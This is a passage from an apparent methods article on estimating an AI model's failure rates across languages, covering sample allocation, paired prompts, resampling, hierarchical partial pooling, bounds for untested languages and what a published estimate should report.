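| Neyman | 3,010 | 490 | 320 | 180 | ±0.33 points | 3.4–10.5% |
| At least 500 each | 2,500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | ±0.34 points | 4.2–8.4% |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±0.50 points | 4.7–7.6% |

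Neyman allocation barely improves on proportional allocation here. A minimum of 500 prompts per stratum cuts the width of the Yoruba interval by more than half, with almost no loss of overall precision. Equal allocation narrows that interval a little more but makes the estimate of the overall rate much less precise.

Neyman allocation can help more when the variability of results differs more between strata. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped test questions by how uncertain a model was about them. Proportional allocation cut the mean squared error to 91 percent of that from simple random sampling, and an approximate version of Neyman's rule cut it to 84 percent.

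The rule requires failure rates that the operator doesn't yet know, so the operator needs a pilot test or a prediction. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports that allocation based on predicted variation can help or harm. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) uses a similar rule to divide human labels between strata when a judge model labels the rest.

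### Using the same prompts in every language

Some questions are hard in any language. If the English sample happens to contain more of them than the Yoruba sample, the gap will look too small. Using the same questions in both languages removes this source of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for one model in two languages:

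SE of the difference = √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r* × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub>)

SE is the standard error of each rate, and *r* is the correlation between results on the same question.

Suppose the 500 Yoruba questions had been translations of 500 English ones, and the assistant failed on 5 in English and 30 in Yoruba, including 4 that it failed in both. The gap is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.01 points, compared with 1.15 if each language had a separate set of 500 questions. For paired results like these, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which is calculated after adding one to the number of questions failed only in Yoruba and one to the number failed only in English. Here the interval is 2.9 to 7.0 points.

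Using the same prompts in both languages saves more testing when the two failure rates are closer together and the same prompts tend to fail in both. An operator needs about 2,300 separate prompts per language to tell a 2 percent failure rate from a 1 percent rate. If four fifths of the prompts that fail in English also fail in the other language, about 1,100 shared prompts are enough.

Using the same prompts in every language makes estimates of the differences between languages more precise, but it makes an average over languages less precise than it would be if all the answers were independent. On MGSM, a translated maths test, Miller got a standard error of 0.86 points when he treated all 2,500 questions as independent, and 1.62 points when he grouped the ten versions of each question together.

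Resampling by prompt is a simple way to handle both effects. The operator draws as many prompts as the test contains, at random and allowing repeats, and keeps each drawn prompt's results in every language. The operator then recalculates the weighted rate, the gaps and the highest rate, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the values for each measure form its interval. Miller considers resampling unnecessary for simple averages, for which a formula is enough, but useful for more complicated sampling plans and estimates.

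Resampling is unreliable when the sample is small or contains no failures. If no Igbo prompt produced a failure, no resample will contain one, and the confidence interval for the failure rate will run from zero to zero. In Arawjo's simulations with up to 100 items, most resampling methods gave intervals that were too narrow. Qiu resampled whole templates and found that, with ten templates, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 85 percent of the time.

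Translating a shared set of prompts into each language is better for measuring the gap between languages. But translated prompts may differ from what Yoruba speakers ask, so questions from real users are better for estimating how often those users see failures.

### Partial pooling for languages with little data

Partial pooling estimates a language's failure rate by combining its own results with the average for all languages, giving its own results more weight when there are more of them. With only 50 prompts in a language, an operator may see no failures by luck, so reporting a rate of zero would be too optimistic. Using only the average would ignore the language's own results.

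Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe how the UK AI Security Institute does this with hierarchical models. A basic version for languages is

failures in language *j* ~ Binomial(*n*<sub>j</sub>, *p*<sub>j</sub>)

ln(*p*<sub>j</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>)) = μ + σ*z*<sub>j</sub>, with *z*<sub>j</sub> ~ Normal(0, 1)

The left side of the second line is the log-odds of a failure. The typical language has log-odds μ, and σ measures how much languages differ. The model estimates both from all the languages together. (The item-response model of safety failures has a similar structure, with added terms for prompts and models.) For given values of μ and σ, the most probable log-odds for a language are those at which

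failures − *n*<sub>j</sub>*p*<sub>j</sub> = (ln(*p*<sub>j</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>)) − μ) / σ²

The right side pulls the estimate towards the typical rate, more when σ is small and less when there are many prompts.

Suppose the operator adds 50 questions each in Igbo, Hausa and Amharic. In the four strata already tested, the log-odds of failure have a mean corresponding to a rate of about 2 percent and a standard deviation of about 0.8. The table uses these values for μ and σ, then repeats the calculation with σ = 0.2.

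| Language | Failures | Raw rate | Pooled, σ = 0.8 | Pooled, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 0 of 50 | 0% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Hausa | 1 of 50 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Amharic | 3 of 50 | 6.0% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Yoruba | 30 of 500 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% |

At σ = 0.8, the estimates are sensible. Igbo no longer looks perfect, and Yoruba's estimate hardly changes because it has ten times as much data. Setting σ = 0.2 amounts to assuming that all languages have nearly the same failure rate. Amharic looks normal, and Yoruba's estimate falls to just over half its measured rate, even with 500 questions.

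This is the main risk of partial pooling for safety work, because operators most need to find the languages that are exceptions. When data are scarce, the analyst's starting assumption about σ can determine the result. In one of Luettgau and colleagues' examples, the assumption implies a 95 percent chance that the spread between groups is below 0.2. They had more than 1,000 answers in each group, which was enough to outweigh the assumption, but 50 answers per language might not be enough.

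An operator can reduce the risk of wrongly declaring a language safe by publishing the raw counts next to the pooled estimates. For Amharic, the pooled rate is 2.2 percent, but the Wilson interval from the raw data runs from 2 to 16 percent, so the pooled rate does not show that the language is safe. Adding the model's exam score in each language as a predictor also helps, because the estimate for Amharic then moves towards the rates for languages that the model handles about equally badly. *DEPART* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to separate the effects of a language itself from effects that appear only in one language model or on one test.

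The model's typical rate also differs from the rate users experience. When Luettgau and colleagues combined a coding score of 47 percent with a reasoning score of 84 percent, their overall estimate fell midway between the two, although there were more than five times as many reasoning questions. For the invented assistant, the typical rate is about 2 percent and the traffic-weighted rate is 1.18 percent. An operator who wants the traffic-weighted rate has to weight the pooled estimates by each language's share of traffic.

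### Languages with no data

A hierarchical model can also give a range of likely failure rates for a language nobody has tested. With a typical rate of 2 percent and σ = 0.8, 95 percent of languages would have rates between 0.4 and 8.9 percent. This range is probably too optimistic, because testers tend to start with the languages that models handle best.

Knowing a language's characteristics is of limited help in estimating a particular model's failure rate in it. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) predicted maths scores in languages left out of the calculation. The prediction error was 3.2 percentage points for a language's average score over many models, but 6.0 points for one model's score in that language. Language characteristics explained 92 percent of the differences between languages, but only 23 percent of the differences in how particular models performed in particular languages.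 An error of 6 points may be tolerable for a maths score, but it is too large to distinguish a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 5 percent.

It is safer to leave untested languages out of the estimate and state their share of traffic. If they make up 1 percent of the assistant's traffic and the four tested strata make up the rest, the overall failure rate must lie between 1.17 percent (if no outputs in the untested languages fail) and 2.17 percent (if all of them do). That range is only one percentage point wide, even though the failure rate in the untested languages is unknown.

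A language's share of traffic does not limit deliberate misuse in this way, so even a short test is much better than none. If 60 independent harmful requests produced no harmful responses, that would put the rate below about 5 percent, provided the responses were usable.

*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a July brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, suggests dividing languages into three tiers: full coverage for high-priority languages, basic coverage for a second group, and at least a minimum safety check for low-resource languages. It also recommends testing deliberate attacks in more languages than ordinary usage would justify.

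### What a published estimate should state

The same brief advises developers to report results by language, dialect or script, type of harm, method of eliciting the response and disagreement between raters, rather than as a single score. It also recommends validating judge models separately in each language and testing the model separately from the finished product, since either the model or its filters may be at fault. The brief covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but its advice applies equally well to false statements. It gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

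In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises its February 2026 report, the US standards agency NIST asks evaluators to say whether a score describes only the questions in the test or the wider population of similar questions. A score for the wider population needs a larger margin of error, because another sample of questions would have given a different score. According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute also call for confidence intervals and measures against judge errors.

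*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), from the government institutes' joint testing exercise, recommends trying different judge models, instructions and instruction languages. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* asks researchers to state which languages they validated the judge in and which they did not, and to report a measure of statistical confidence for each language.

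For the invented assistant, a report that lets readers check the estimate and apply it to their own traffic might contain the following.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System tested | Model version, system prompt, filters and test dates |
| Failure and denominator | Answers with at least one false statement, as a share of all questions, including those declined |
| Source of prompts | User questions from one month of logs, no more than one per conversation |
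| Strata and weights | Four strata with their traffic shares, and the error rate of the language identifier |
| Results by stratum | Yoruba: 30 failures in 500, 6.0% (4.2–8.4%), and the same for the others |
| Combined results | Weighted rate 1.18% (0.84–1.53%); highest rate 6.0%, in Yoruba |
| Labelling | Speakers of each language labelled every answer; agreement between them in each language |
| Unusable and unscored responses | Number in each stratum, and how the calculation treats them |
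| Untested traffic | Other languages, 1% of messages |

A failure rate can be misleading without a count of the responses that went unscored. On one of Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, Apertus-70B gave harmful help in 9.0 percent of scored responses in Amharic and 19.5 percent in Albanian. But the model got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts. The researchers warn that results in such languages come from fewer responses, which are not a random sample of all responses.
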